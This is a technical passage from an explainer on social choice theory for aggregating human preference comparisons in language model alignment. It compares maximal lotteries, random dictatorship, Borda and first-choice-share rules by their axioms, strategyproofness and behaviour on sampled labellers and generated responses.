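A rule is strategyproof if no labeller can get a distribution they prefer by misreporting their ranking. A developer using such a rule has less reason to worry that labellers are misreporting strategically. Random dictatorship is strategyproof because a misreport can only matter when the rule draws that labeller's ranking, and then it can only replace their favourite with something worse.

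Maximal lotteries are not strategyproof. In an example from Brandt and colleagues, two people rank a, b, c, two rank b, c, a and one ranks c, a, b. The maximal lottery gives a 60%, and b and c 20% each. If one of the people who rank b, c, a instead reports c, a, b, the probabilities become 20% for a, 20% for b and 60% for c. The false report helps that person because it moves 40 percentage points from their last choice, a, to their second choice, c. Nobody can manipulate a maximal lottery in this way when there is a Condorcet winner, but cycles make it possible. Brandt and colleagues prove that no Condorcet-consistent rule is strategyproof under pairwise-comparison preferences when there are at least four responses and the number of voters is odd and at least five.

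**Proportionality.** Kim and colleagues require a response's probability to keep pace with the share of people who rank it first:

probability of a ≥ α × share who rank a first, with α greater than 0 and at most 1.

If α is 1, the probabilities must match the shares exactly. The definition lets α vary with the profile, so the weakest version only requires every response that is somebody's favourite to get some probability. Developers might want this so that a model used by millions reflects minority views as well as the largest group's. Borda and maximal lotteries fail even the weakest version. Borda gives A no probability although 40 of the hundred labellers rank it first, and the maximal lottery gives red no probability.

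**Bounded gain from manipulation.** Kim and colleagues also limit what a group can achieve by lying together. If a share w of people rank a first, then whatever rankings they report,

probability of a ≤ γ₁ × w + γ₂, with γ₁ greater than 0 and γ₁ + γ₂ = 1.

With γ₁ at 0.5, a group of 40% could raise its favourite's probability to at most 70%. Only a group containing everyone could make its favourite certain. Borda fails this test, since 10 of the hundred labellers made A win by lying. Maximal lotteries fail even when nobody lies, because 51% of people can make their favourite certain by ranking it first. Random dictatorship limits each group's influence to its exact share of the population.

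A rule can't satisfy both proportionality and Condorcet consistency. If 60% of people prefer a to b and the other 40% prefer b to a, Condorcet consistency requires b to have zero probability, but proportionality requires it to have at least α × 40%, where α > 0.

The proof uses only two responses and holds for any α. A developer can compromise between the two aims but can't achieve both, even with a better algorithm or a larger dataset.

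### Gibbard's theorem

*Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) shows that every strategyproof rule that turns strict rankings into probabilities is a fixed random mixture of unilateral and duple rules. A unilateral rule depends on only one voter's ranking, and a duple rule can choose only between two particular options.

With at least three options, adding Pareto efficiency leaves only mixtures of dictatorships, a result that Gibbard credits to Hugo Sonnenschein. The proof takes two steps:

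- The mixture can't contain a duple rule. That rule would always give some probability to its two options, even when everyone preferred a third.
- Each unilateral rule must return its voter's favourite. If it sometimes returned another option, the other voters might all prefer that favourite too, and the result would be inefficient.

Anonymity then requires every voter to have the same chance of being the dictator, which leaves random dictatorship.

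Gibbard described random dictatorship as unattractive and proved that it fails a test of efficiency based on expected utility. Suppose half of a population values A at 1, B at 0.8 and C at 0, and the other half values C at 1, B at 0.8 and A at 0. Random dictatorship picks A or C with equal probability, so everyone gets an expected value of 0.5. Always picking B would give everyone 0.8. A strategyproof rule can avoid every loss of this kind only if the same voter always decides the outcome.

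The theorem also implies that no method using only preference probabilities over three or more responses can be both efficient and strategyproof, because random dictatorship requires knowing each person's favourite response, which pairwise comparisons don't always reveal.

Other rules become possible if we drop efficiency. Gibbard mentions a proposal by Richard Zeckhauser to give each voter several tickets for their first choice, fewer for their second, and so on, then draw one ticket. With two tickets for first place, one for second and none for third, each response's probability is proportional to its Borda score. The hundred labellers would get A 35% of the time, B 37% and C 28%. A developer could calculate these probabilities from comparisons alone, and no labeller would gain by lying. But the five people would get green 13% of the time, even though all of them prefer red. It is simpler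 to ask labellers for their favourite among the candidates, which takes little extra work.

Gibbard allowed voters to hold any ranking and any utilities. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, instead assume that a system makes a series of choices between two options and that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features. A separate majority vote on each choice is then strategyproof, because only which option a person prefers counts, and exaggerating the preference achieves nothing. They also prove that one set of model parameters can reproduce the average effects of random dictatorship, so a developer wouldn't need to train a model for each person and pick one at random. These results require the features to capture everything people care about.

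### Two theorems that lead to maximal lotteries

Brandl, Brandt and Seedig prove that, under conditions such as continuity, maximal lotteries are the only rule that satisfies both population consistency and composition consistency. They also prove that no deterministic rule satisfies both. Maximal lotteries handle merged groups well, like the rule Borda favoured, and respect majorities, as Condorcet insisted a rule should. They do both by randomising when the majorities form a cycle.

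An alternative version of the theorem replaces composition consistency with ordinary independence of clones and Condorcet consistency. Random dictatorship satisfies every condition in that version except Condorcet consistency. So someone who accepts population consistency and independence of clones still has to decide whether a majority's choice should always win.

Of the axioms in these theorems, only population consistency rules out cubing every margin before finding the maximal lottery. With the hundred labellers, cubing changes the probabilities of A, B and C from 50%, 20% and 30% to 78%, 5% and 17%, yet the altered rule still satisfies composition consistency and Condorcet consistency. These theorems therefore give a developer who doesn't care about population consistency no reason to prefer 50% to 78% for A.

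*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) extends the theorem from population shares to finite groups of voters. It also shows that the theorem requires infinitely many possible options. With finitely many, other rules can meet the same conditions, although any extra lotteries they return are approximately maximal. Maura-Rivero and colleagues define the possible responses as all texts up to a maximum length. This set is enormous but finite, so strictly speaking the theorem doesn't apply to their setting.

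Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that if a group's preferences must form a consistent ranking, respect unanimous preferences and satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives, then one person must be a dictator. A 2017 paper by Brandl and Brandt avoids this result by letting the group choose among distributions and allowing its preferences to be cyclic. Given anonymity and at least five options, exactly one method then satisfies Arrow's other two conditions. It compares distributions by expected margin, and the distributions it ranks highest are the maximal lotteries.

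The theorem holds only if every person has pairwise-comparison preferences over distributions. Someone who ranks A above B and B above C must then be indifferent between always getting B and getting A or C with equal chance, however terrible they find C. If C were dangerous medical advice, most people would prefer always getting B. Brandl and Brandt prove that, on any sufficiently varied set of preferences over at least four options, anonymity and Arrow's axioms are compatible only if everyone's preferences take this form. People who maximise expected utility have such preferences only if they sort responses into at most two levels, such as acceptable and unacceptable.

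Brandl and Brandt defend the assumption by citing experiments in which many people chose the option more likely to win a direct comparison. Those experiments make the assumption a reasonable description of some choices, but they don't establish that it suits choices where one outcome is much worse than the rest.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend maximal lotteries as the only probabilistic rule that satisfies the key demands of Arrow's theorem. This is true only if people ignore how much better or worse one response is than another, a restriction that papers on alignment often leave out. This result therefore doesn't address the complaint that comparisons lose information about how strongly people feel.

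### Generated responses and sampled labellers

Voting theory usually assumes a fixed list of candidates and a complete set of ballots. In model training, a language model generates the candidates, and a small sample of people judges some of them. Halpern and colleagues add that a reward model can satisfy an axiom while the policy trained on it does not. Axioms about distributions avoid this problem because they apply to the policy itself, but they still have to work with data unlike what voting theory usually assumes.

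Independence of clones is an appealing property for generated text, but it covers only exact clones. Suppose 51 of 100 labellers prefer B to A, so the maximal lottery always returns B. Now add a new wording of B that 60 people prefer to the original. If everyone ranks both wordings on the same side of A, the maximal lottery returns the new wording with probability 100%. If instead two people rank the original wording first, A second and the new wording last, A beats the new wording by 51 to 49. This completes a cycle, and A's probability rises from 0 to 83%. Under random dictatorship, A's probability is 49% in all three cases.

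Sampling causes a similar problem for any rule that follows majorities. If 60% of the population prefers A to B, a random sample of 17 labellers will contain a majority for B about 20% of the time, and a Condorcet-consistent rule will then always answer B. Random dictatorship makes a smaller error, and its probabilities are right on average across samples. The sampling problem matters less when the population is almost evenly divided, because either answer would then please about half of it.

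One weakness of using first-choice shares with generated candidates is that they ignore everything below first place, so a compromise that everyone ranks second gets zero probability. Another is that proportionality guarantees some probability to the favourite of any group, no matter how small the group is or what it wants.

How much strategyproofness matters depends on who supplies the labels. Paid contractors who will never use the model have little reason to lie about their preferences. A public consultation on how a model should discuss abortion could attract organised campaigns. In that case, a limit on what a group can gain by lying is more useful than a guarantee about individuals. Participation matters least for contractors, who take part because they are paid.

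Pareto efficiency is the easiest axiom to defend in every setting. Some protection against clones is almost as valuable, but it needs to cover approximate clones as well as exact ones. Condorcet consistency is harder to justify when samples are small and majorities are narrow.

### Four rules compared

The last column below describes Kim and colleagues' rule, which estimates from comparisons what the first-choice shares could be. A dash marks a property that is not among the axioms they set for the rule. The participation row assumes pairwise-comparison preferences.

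| Property | Borda | Maximal lotteries | Random dictatorship | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto efficiency | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Condorcet consistency | no | yes | no | no |
| Smith consistency | no | yes | no | no |
| Removing an unused response changes nothing | no | yes | yes | – |
| A new response never raises an old one's probability | no | no | yes | – |
| Independence of exact clones | no | yes | yes | – |
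| Monotonicity | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Population consistency | yes | yes | yes | – |
| Participation | yes | yes | yes | – |
| Strategyproofness | no | no | yes | – |
| Proportionality to first choices | no | no | yes | yes |
| Bounded gain from manipulation | no | no | yes | yes |
| Needs only pairwise comparisons | yes | yes | no | yes |

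## How does a maximal lottery turn comparisons into probabilities?

A maximal lottery is a distribution over responses that no other distribution beats in expected margin. Finding one means solving a simple two-player game. When three responses form a Condorcet cycle, the solution is a formula short enough to use by hand.

### The margin game

The input is the margin matrix M, a table in which the entry M(a, b) is the margin of response a over response b. For the hundred labellers it looks like this:

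| | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.30 | −0.20 |
| B | −0.30 | 0 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.20 | −0.50 | 0 |

Each entry is the negative of its mirror image across the diagonal, because A's lead over B is B's deficit against A. The matrix is the average of one matrix per labeller, each containing only 1, −1 and 0. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) calculates this average for a balanced cycle of three labellers, where every step has a margin of one third.

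Now imagine two players who each choose a response without seeing the other's choice. The first player scores the margin of their response over the other player's, and the second player scores the negative of that. The game is therefore zero-sum. It is also symmetric, since both players have the same options and neither has an advantage. Players may choose at random. If the first draws from a distribution p and the second from q, the first player's average score is

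sum over all a and b of p(a) × q(b) × M(a, b).

A maximal lottery is a distribution p for which this score is never negative, whatever q is. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* translates the score into a win rate. If a random labeller compares a response drawn from p with one drawn from q, the labeller prefers the response from p with probability ½ plus half the score. So a maximal lottery wins at least half of its comparisons against any other distribution.

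A maximal lottery always exists, even when the majorities form a cycle. Let v be the highest average score that the first player can guarantee. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the second player can keep the first player's average from exceeding v, so the highest average score the second player can guarantee is −v. The players are in identical positions, so v and −v must be equal, which makes v zero. The first player therefore has a distribution that never scores below zero on average, and that distribution is a maximal lottery.

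There is usually only one maximal lottery, although ties can produce several. If labellers split exactly evenly between two responses, every mixture of the two is maximal.

To find a maximal lottery, it is enough to check p against single responses, because the score against a mixture is an average of the scores against the responses in it. That leaves a list of linear conditions:

- p(a) ≥ 0 for every response a
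- the probabilities p(a) add up to 1
- for every response b, the sum over a of p(a) × M(a, b) is at least 0

Finding numbers that meet these conditions is a linear program, a standard problem that computers solve quickly even for thousands of responses. A matrix covering every text a language model could produce would be too large to write down, so training methods approximate the solution in other ways.

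### The lottery for the hundred labellers

For the hundred labellers, the solution is to answer A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%. Its expected margins are:

- against A: 0.2 × (−0.30) + 0.3 × 0.20 = −0.06 + 0.06 = 0
- against B: 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.3 × (−0.50) = 0.15 − 0.15 = 0
- against C: 0.5 × (−0.20) + 0.2 × 0.50 = −0.10 + 0.10 = 0

Every response ties with the lottery, so every mixture of responses does too. Other distributions lose to at least one response. Always answering B, the Borda winner, loses to A by 30 percentage points. Giving each response a probability of one third loses to B by about 7 points, and the random dictatorship probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25% lose to A by 5.5 points.

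The same reasoning gives a rule for any three-way cycle. Say A beats B by a margin of x, B beats C by y, and C beats A by z, where all three margins are positive. A maximal lottery must give all three responses some probability. If it left out C and gave B any probability, it would lose to A. If it left out C and always chose A, it would lose to C. Leaving out A or B fails in the same way.

The lottery must also tie with each response exactly. Its expected margin against itself is zero, and that margin is a weighted average of its margins against A, B and C. None of those is negative, so all of them must be zero. The ties with A and B give

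z × p(C) = x × p(B) and x × p(A) = y × p(C),

and therefore p(A) : p(B) : p(C) = y : z : x.

Each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. A's 50% comes from B's margin over C, B's 20% from C's margin over A, and C's 30% from A's margin over B. The three margins add up to 1 in this example, so they need no rescaling.

B has the highest Borda score but the lowest probability. The lottery includes B because B beats C, and C beats A. C's lead over A is the smallest of the three margins, so a small probability on B is enough to offset it. B's large win over C lowers B's own probability, because the more heavily B beats C, the more probability the lottery must put on A to avoid losing to B. If 10 of the 40 people who rank A, B, C ranked A, C, B instead, B's margin over C would fall from 0.50 to 0.30, and B's probability would rise from 20% to 25%.

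The lottery depends only on the ratios between the margins. Leads of 3, 5 and 2 points would produce the same lottery as leads of 30, 50 and 20, so the probabilities cannot be used to tell whether the population is deeply divided or almost indifferent. They are also hard to estimate when the contests are close. With 17 labellers, the sampling error of a margin is about 24 points, which could easily reverse a cycle or create one where the population has none.

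### When does the lottery mix?

Liu and colleagues prove that, if no two responses tie, the maximal lottery gives probability to more than one response exactly when there is no Condorcet winner. A Condorcet winner beats every lottery that gives any probability to another response, so always choosing it is the only maximal lottery. Conversely, if always choosing one response is maximal, no other response beats it. Since there are no ties, that response beats all the others and is therefore a Condorcet winner.

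A mixture must contain at least three responses. If it contained only two, one would beat the other and therefore also beat the mixture.

A cycle doesn't guarantee mixing, because a response outside the cycle may beat everything in it. When the lottery mixes, it gives probability only to responses in the Smith set, but some of them may get none. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, four responses form a cycle and every majority is two to one. The fourth response beats the first but loses to the second and third. The lottery gives each of the first three a probability of one third and the fourth zero, because the mixture beats the fourth by 11 percentage points on average.

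Liu and colleagues study how often there is no Condorcet winner under two models of random rankings. In the first, impartial culture, each labeller is equally likely to hold any ranking. In the second, the Luce model, each response has a weight. A labeller picks a first choice with probability proportional to its weight, then picks a second choice from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on.

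They prove that in both models the probability of a Condorcet winner approaches zero as the number of responses n grows, provided there are at least three labellers and the weights stay within fixed limits. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it shrinks in proportion to

n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉),

where m is the number of labellers and ⌈m/2⌉ is half of m, rounded up. With three labellers the exponent is −½, so having 100 times as many responses makes a Condorcet winner about ten times less likely. With an even number of labellers the exponent is −1. The probability still approaches zero if some labellers have arbitrary preferences, as long as more than half follow the Luce model.

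The result settles an old mathematical question. Garman and Kamien conjectured in 1968 that the probability approaches zero under impartial culture, where every ranking is equally likely, and May proved it in 1971. In 2022, Sauermann found the exact rate for odd numbers of labellers, but that proof relied on the same assumption.

The result is weaker than it looks as a prediction about language models. In a large population that follows the Luce model, the share who prefer a to b is a's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. This is the Bradley–Terry formula, which doesn't allow cycles, and if one response has the largest weight, it is the population's Condorcet winner. Cycles appear in the theorem because the number of labellers stays fixed while the number of responses grows without limit, so a small sample of labellers decides more and more comparisons. When a lottery spreads probability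 over several responses for this reason, it mostly reflects which labellers happened to take part.

It can also take many responses to get close to the limit. Suppose there are three labellers and one response has 100 times the weight of each of its rivals. A simple bound shows that it is a Condorcet winner at least 99.9% of the time against three rivals, and at least 70% of the time against 1,000. Liu and colleagues' upper bound includes a factor of (2B/A)^(2m), where B/A is the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest. With three labellers and a ratio of 10, that factor is 64 million, so the bound is too loose to be useful for a typical set of responses.

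### How often do real preferences have a winner?

Real rankings look quite different from random ones. *BallotRank* (2026) counted Condorcet winners in two collections of political elections and in polls from the Condorcet Internet Voting Service, a free website. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) counted them in a broader collection that includes sports results and city rankings.

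| Rankings | Share with a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|
| 538 US ranked-choice elections | 99.6% |
| 1,070 Scottish council elections | 98.7% |
| 22,309 online polls | 73.6% |
| Broader collection | 86% |
| City rankings within that collection | 37% |

Some of the missing winners are due to ties rather than cycles. In another 8% of the broader collection, and 28% of the city rankings, some option ties with at least one rival but loses to none. Always choosing that option would still be a maximal lottery. In the remaining 6% of the collection, and 35% of the city rankings, every option loses to another.

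Complete orderings are also common. *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting* (2017) examined 354 sets of majority preferences without ties from PrefLib, a public library of preference data on subjects such as films, sushi and motor racing. Only about 60 contained a cycle. *How Likely Are Large Elections Tied?* (2020) also found that ties followed a different pattern in real elections than in simulations where all rankings were equally likely.

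Elections usually have many voters and few candidates, while preference data for language models often have the reverse. *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) is a closer comparison, in which professional designers compared images from four AI models. Five designers judged each prompt, with 80 prompts for each of nine criteria, such as typography and colour. If the designers had ranked the images at random, about 21% of prompts would have produced a cycle. The rate of cycles was no higher than that for any criterion, and the designers agreed with one another more than chance would predict. No designer's own choices contained a cycle.

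*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found a cycle among 20 text responses for 57% of prompts. But its five voters were reward models, not people, trained on five attributes from a dataset called HelpSteer2, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. Two of them scored shorter or simpler responses higher, which can conflict with helpfulness. The reward models also matched held-out human ratings only 59 to 78% of the time.

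Even so, these voters' rankings were far from random. Five people who ranked 20 responses at random would produce about 79 three-way cycles per prompt on average. In the experiment, 43% of prompts had no cycle, and another third had between one and nine cycles of any length. The 57% of prompts with a cycle include some where one response beat all the others and the cycle was among the rest, so the lottery would mix responses on fewer than 57% of prompts.

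On Chatbot Arena, a website now called LMArena, visitors enter a prompt and choose between answers from two AI models. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) analysed these votes and found that GPT-4 beat every other model selected for the analysis, although the models as a whole didn't form a consistent order. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) analysed 33,000 conversations with 20 models and found a cycle among three small ones. Both analyses pool votes from many prompts to compare models, so they don't show how often people's preferences between answers to the same prompt form cycles.

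Some observed cycles may disappear with more data. In *Game Arena* (2026), eight AI models played 31,472 games of Werewolf. The win records contained cycles in smaller samples of the games but not in the full set. These were game results rather than human preferences, but small samples can create false cycles in both.

This evidence suggests that a maximal lottery over a handful of responses would usually put all its probability on one of them. It could spread probability over several responses more often when there are dozens of candidates and few labellers, which is also when sampling error is largest. None of these studies measures how often people's rankings of text responses to a single prompt lack a Condorcet winner, which is the most relevant quantity.

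### What a 49% minority gets

If 51% of labellers prefer one of two responses, the maximal lottery always picks that response and never the one the other 49% prefer. If 2% of labellers then switch to the other response, the lottery always picks that one instead.

Liu and colleagues describe mixing as a way to preserve minority preferences without a penalty to keep the policy spread out, and contrast it with RLHF, which collapses to one response. The contrast holds when there is no Condorcet winner and the KL penalty is close to zero. With two responses and a 51 to 49 split, both methods collapse to the majority's response as the penalty approaches zero. If τ is 0.1 and the reference model assigns the two responses equal probability, RLHF still gives the minority's response about 40% of the time. The exact maximal lottery never gives it, though a KL penalty would spread out the lottery's probabilities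 too.

Even when the lottery mixes, it can give no probability to a large group's favourite response. Suppose the hundred labellers all rank a fourth response, D, last. Another 80 people join who all rank D first, followed by A, B and C in the same proportions as the original hundred. D is the favourite of 44% of the population, twice the share of any other response. But D loses to each of the others by 100 votes to 80, and the margins between A, B and C haven't changed. The lottery remains 50% A, 20% B, 30% C and 0% D.

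A maximal lottery uses randomness to resolve cycles among majorities. It may happen to give a minority's favourite some probability, but that probability doesn't depend on how many people hold each view.

### Changing the payoffs

The game can also use payoffs other than the margin. In *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) replace the preference probability t = P(a over b) with a function Ψ(t) and work out which functions preserve the useful properties of a maximal lottery. Setting Ψ(t) = t gives the original lottery, since adding a constant to every payoff or multiplying every payoff by the same positive number doesn't change the solution.

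They assume that no pair ties. The second and third conditions below also assume that Ψ has no jump at ½.

| Property | Condition on Ψ |
|---|---|
| Always returns a Condorcet winner if there is one | Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(½) when t is above ½, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(½) when t is below ½ |
| Also mixes whenever there is no Condorcet winner | the condition above, and Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) ≥ 2Ψ(½) |
| Gives probability only to the Smith set | the first condition, and Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(½) |

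The first condition requires only that the payoff for winning is never lower than the payoff for a tie, and that the payoff for losing is always lower. The payoff doesn't have to increase with the size of the majority. The third condition makes the game symmetric, so one player's gain from a comparison equals the other's loss.

Many functions meet all three conditions. One is the log-odds, log(t / (1 − t)). When the Bradley–Terry model holds, the log-odds equal the difference between two rewards, and the game has the same solution as maximising reward without a KL penalty. Another is a step function that counts only who wins. It has a jump at ½, but Shi and colleagues prove separately that it also keeps the lottery within the Smith set. The three-way rule gives the following results for the hundred labellers:

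| Payoff | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Log-odds | 52% | 19% | 29% |
| Who wins | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The choice of payoff affects how the lottery divides probability within a cycle, but all three versions mix in the same cases. Shi and colleagues prove that no smooth payoff can make the solution match an arbitrary target distribution in general, even when preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model.

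These conditions also matter when a neural network estimates the preference probabilities, because its errors have the same effect as changing the payoffs. A Condorcet winner still gets all the probability if the network correctly predicts which response the majority prefers in every pair and rates each response as equal to itself. The majority's preference is easy to predict when 75% of people share it but difficult when only 51% do.

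Shi and colleagues point out that several preference models in use don't guarantee the symmetry condition, which requires P(a over b) and P(b over a) to add up to 1. For example, a network might score a response higher when it comes first in the input. The trained policy could then give probability to responses outside the Smith set. Running the network on both orders and averaging the results would restore the symmetry.

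### Near-duplicate responses

Maximal lotteries withstand exact clones but not approximate ones, and Halpern and colleagues warn that the lottery can change however close the copy is.

The three-way rule explains why a new wording of B raised A's probability from 0 to 83% in the earlier example. B beat A by 2 points, A beat the new wording by 2 points, and the new wording beat the original by 20 points. A's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two responses, which are two wordings of the same answer, so A gets 20 parts out of 24, or 83%. If all three margins were 100 times smaller, labellers could barely tell the wordings apart, but A would still get 83%.

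This problem arises because A and B were almost tied. If the original lottery is unique, adding a copy of a response can change the total probabilities only slightly, as long as the copy's margins against the other responses are close enough to those of the response it copies. If B had beaten A by 20 points, a rewording of B that did one or two points worse would still have beaten A, and A's probability would have stayed at zero. Near-duplicates therefore cause the most trouble on questions where people are closely divided.

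### From voting to ranking AI systems

Researchers have rediscovered maximal lotteries several times since Kreweras and Fishburn described them. Voting researchers have called the idea the "game theory method". *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2015), which studies algorithms that learn from pairwise comparisons, called it the von Neumann winner. The paper argued for it over Copeland's rule because a Copeland winner can lose to an option with fewer majority wins, and adding clones can change which options win under Copeland's rule.

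More recently, researchers have used maximal lotteries to compare AI models. Public leaderboards usually fit a Bradley–Terry score to people's votes, so releasing several similar versions of a model can change the ranking of the others. A maximal lottery avoids this when the versions are exact clones. It produces a group of top models instead of a ranking, although *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* gets a ranking by applying the method repeatedly.

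*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* uses an example with three models and two groups of users to show how sensitive the lottery is to who votes. English speakers prefer model 1 to model 2, model 2 to model 3, and model 1 to model 3. Spanish speakers agree about the first two pairs but prefer model 3 to model 1. Within each group, every margin is 60 points. By the three-way rule, if 49% of users speak English, models 1 and 3 each get 49.5% and model 2 gets 1%. If 51% speak English, model 1 gets 100%.

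The paper also found large differences between groups in real votes. When LMArena votes were divided by the language of the prompt, the ordinary maximal lottery chose a single model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. But for the five most disputed pairs of models, two randomly chosen language groups disagreed about the winner 42 to 47% of the time.

The paper's worst-case variant, the robust lottery, spread the probability over four models when it allowed for any mix of the language groups: Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4. This raised the win rate in the worst-served group and modestly lowered it in the best-served one. It also made the results more stable. The gap between win rates on the votes used to choose the lottery and on held-out votes fell from about 6% to about 2%.

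## Can the probabilities match the share of people holding each view?

Random dictatorship requires the share of labellers who rank each response first, which pairwise comparisons don't always reveal. A method that uses only the pairwise totals can still match those shares exactly for some populations, but for others it can only approximate them, sometimes roughly.

### What pairwise totals leave out

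Suppose labellers split evenly on every pair of three responses. Several populations fit that description, including these:

| Population | Rank A first | Rank B first | Rank C first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half A, B, C and half C, B, A | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Half B, A, C and half C, A, B | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Half A, C, B and half B, C, A | 50% | 50% | 0% |

No single policy can match the first-choice shares of all three populations. The problem also arises without ties, as in an example from Kim and colleagues where two thirds of labellers prefer A to B, two thirds prefer A to C, and two thirds prefer B to C. The labellers might be split equally among the rankings A > B > C, B > A > C, and C > A > B, so that each response is the favourite of a third of them. Or two thirds might rank A > B > C and the rest C > B > A, so that B is nobody's favourite.

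The even splits also limit what a method can guarantee. Any policy it returns gives at least one of the three responses a probability of one third or less. In two of the three populations, that response is the favourite of half the labellers, so its probability is at most two thirds of its share.

The same argument works for any number of responses, M. At least one response gets a probability of 1/M or less. If half of a population ranks that response first and the other half ranks all the responses in reverse order, every pair is still tied. The response's share is then one half, so its probability is at most 2/M of its share. Kim and colleagues conclude that no method using only pairwise totals can guarantee every group more than 2/M of its share in every population. The limit is 10% for 20 responses and 2% for 100.

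First-choice shares are even harder to recover if some of the apparent disagreement is noise. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous forced choices reveal which way a population leans but not how much of the split is lasting disagreement. Such choices also can't show how many people had no real preference and picked a response because they had to.

Asking the same labeller the same question twice helps with the first problem. Suppose 60% of answers favour A. If 60% of people firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B, everyone gives the same answer both times. If each person picks at random, with a 60% chance of A each time, only 52% of people repeat their answer. Letting labellers abstain helps with the second problem. Saravanan and colleagues checked their estimates on synthetic data, which doesn't account for the possibility that real labellers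 might remember their previous answers.

Some people may have no first choice to count. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) describes people whose own priorities conflict, such as someone who must choose between saving their mother and saving a thousand strangers. If they are forced to choose, their answer may be arbitrary. In the paper's simulations, letting people report indecision also reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences.

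### What extra questions reveal

Pairwise totals don't show which answers came from the same person. With three responses, two comparisons per labeller are enough to find the share who rank each response first, because the labellers who prefer A to both B and C are exactly those who rank A first. With four or more responses, two comparisons per labeller don't determine these shares in general, and finding one person's favourite among M responses takes M − 1 comparisons. Zhang and colleagues asked for the favourite directly, which is quicker.

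That settles the shares only for the responses that labellers saw. To predict the shares for new responses, a developer needs an assumption about how people's preferences carry over to them. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) describes each response by a list of features and each labeller by a list of weights, so that a labeller's utility for a response is a weighted sum of its features. The paper examines what a developer could learn about the distribution of weights in the population from very few questions per person.

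Suppose responses differ in length and formality. In one population, half of the people want long responses, half want short ones, and nobody cares about formality. In another, half want formal responses, half want informal ones, and nobody cares about length. If the two responses in a comparison differ in both length and formality, each population splits evenly between them.

We can tell the two populations apart by asking each person two questions. The first offers a long formal response or a short informal one, and the second offers a long informal response or a short formal one. In the first population, everyone picks the long response both times or the short response both times. In the second, everyone picks one long response and one short one. The totals for each question are still 50–50 in both populations, so the difference shows up only in each person's pair of answers.

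Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person identify the entire distribution of weights. One answer per person, collected over many different comparisons, is enough to find the average weights and certain other statistics of the distribution, but not how far the weights spread around the average. That spread depends on products of weights, which become measurable with two answers from the same person.

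One graded comparison per person can also be enough to learn the distribution of weights. Labellers report only whether they prefer the first response by more than a fixed amount, and almost any amount works. A developer who knew the distribution could calculate the share of people who would rank each response first, even for responses that nobody had compared.

These theorems assume that utilities are weighted sums of known features. They also assume that the developer can produce a pair of responses that differ in any chosen direction, for example only in formality. The result on two comparisons extends to labellers who answer with some randomness, as in the Bradley–Terry model.

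Best-of-three questions provide similar information. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) assume that people's utilities follow a normal distribution and that utilities for different responses can be correlated. If all responses have the same average utility, every pair splits evenly whatever the correlations are, so pairwise data can't reveal the correlations. They prove that best-of-three choices reveal them. The share of people who rank three responses in the order i, j, k equals the share who prefer j to k minus the share who choose j as the best of the three, so the two kinds of data together give the share of people holding each ranking.

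The number of answers required grows roughly with the square of the number of responses. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues also show that no method of analysing the answers could avoid this growth.

In the tests, each model predicted which of two items a person would prefer, given that person's ranking of four others. On one synthetic dataset with strong correlations and equal averages, the standard model without correlations was right 50% of the time and the best-of-three model 79%. Gains on real data were much smaller, with accuracy rising from 66% to 68% on sushi rankings and hardly changing on film ratings from Netflix and MovieLens, where some films were more popular than others.

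Correlations still affected which items to offer together. The standard model's two-item sushi menu had two kinds of tuna. The best-of-three model's menu replaced one with sea urchin, which divides opinion but appeals to people who like tuna less.

Instead of asking more questions, developers might be able to measure how long labellers take to answer. Halpern and colleagues cite research on these response times, which can indicate how strongly a labeller prefers one response. But none of these methods can recover first-choice shares from an existing dataset that records only anonymous pairwise choices.

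### A cap on each share

Kim and colleagues designed a rule for that kind of dataset. It starts with each response's worst head-to-head result:

u(a) = the smallest value of P(a over b) among all other responses b.

The share of labellers who rank response a first can't exceed P(a over b) for any other response b, because everyone who ranks a first also prefers it to b. If only 40% of labellers prefer A to C, at most 40% can have A as their favourite.

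The policy divides probability in proportion to these caps:

π(a) = u(a) / (sum of u over all responses).

For the hundred labellers, A's worst result is 0.40 against C, B's is 0.35 against A, and C's is 0.25 against B. The first row of the table shows the resulting policy, the second row covers the five people choosing colours, and the third row uses the example in which two thirds prefer A to B, A to C, and B to C.

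| Comparisons | Caps | Sum of caps | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hundred labellers (A, B, C) | 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 1 | 40%, 35%, 25% |
| Five people (red, blue, green) | 0.40, 0.60, 0 | 1 | 40%, 60%, 0% |
| Two-thirds majorities (A, B, C) | 0.67, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.33 | 50%, 25%, 25% |
| Every pair tied (A, B, C) | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 1.5 | 33%, 33%, 33% |

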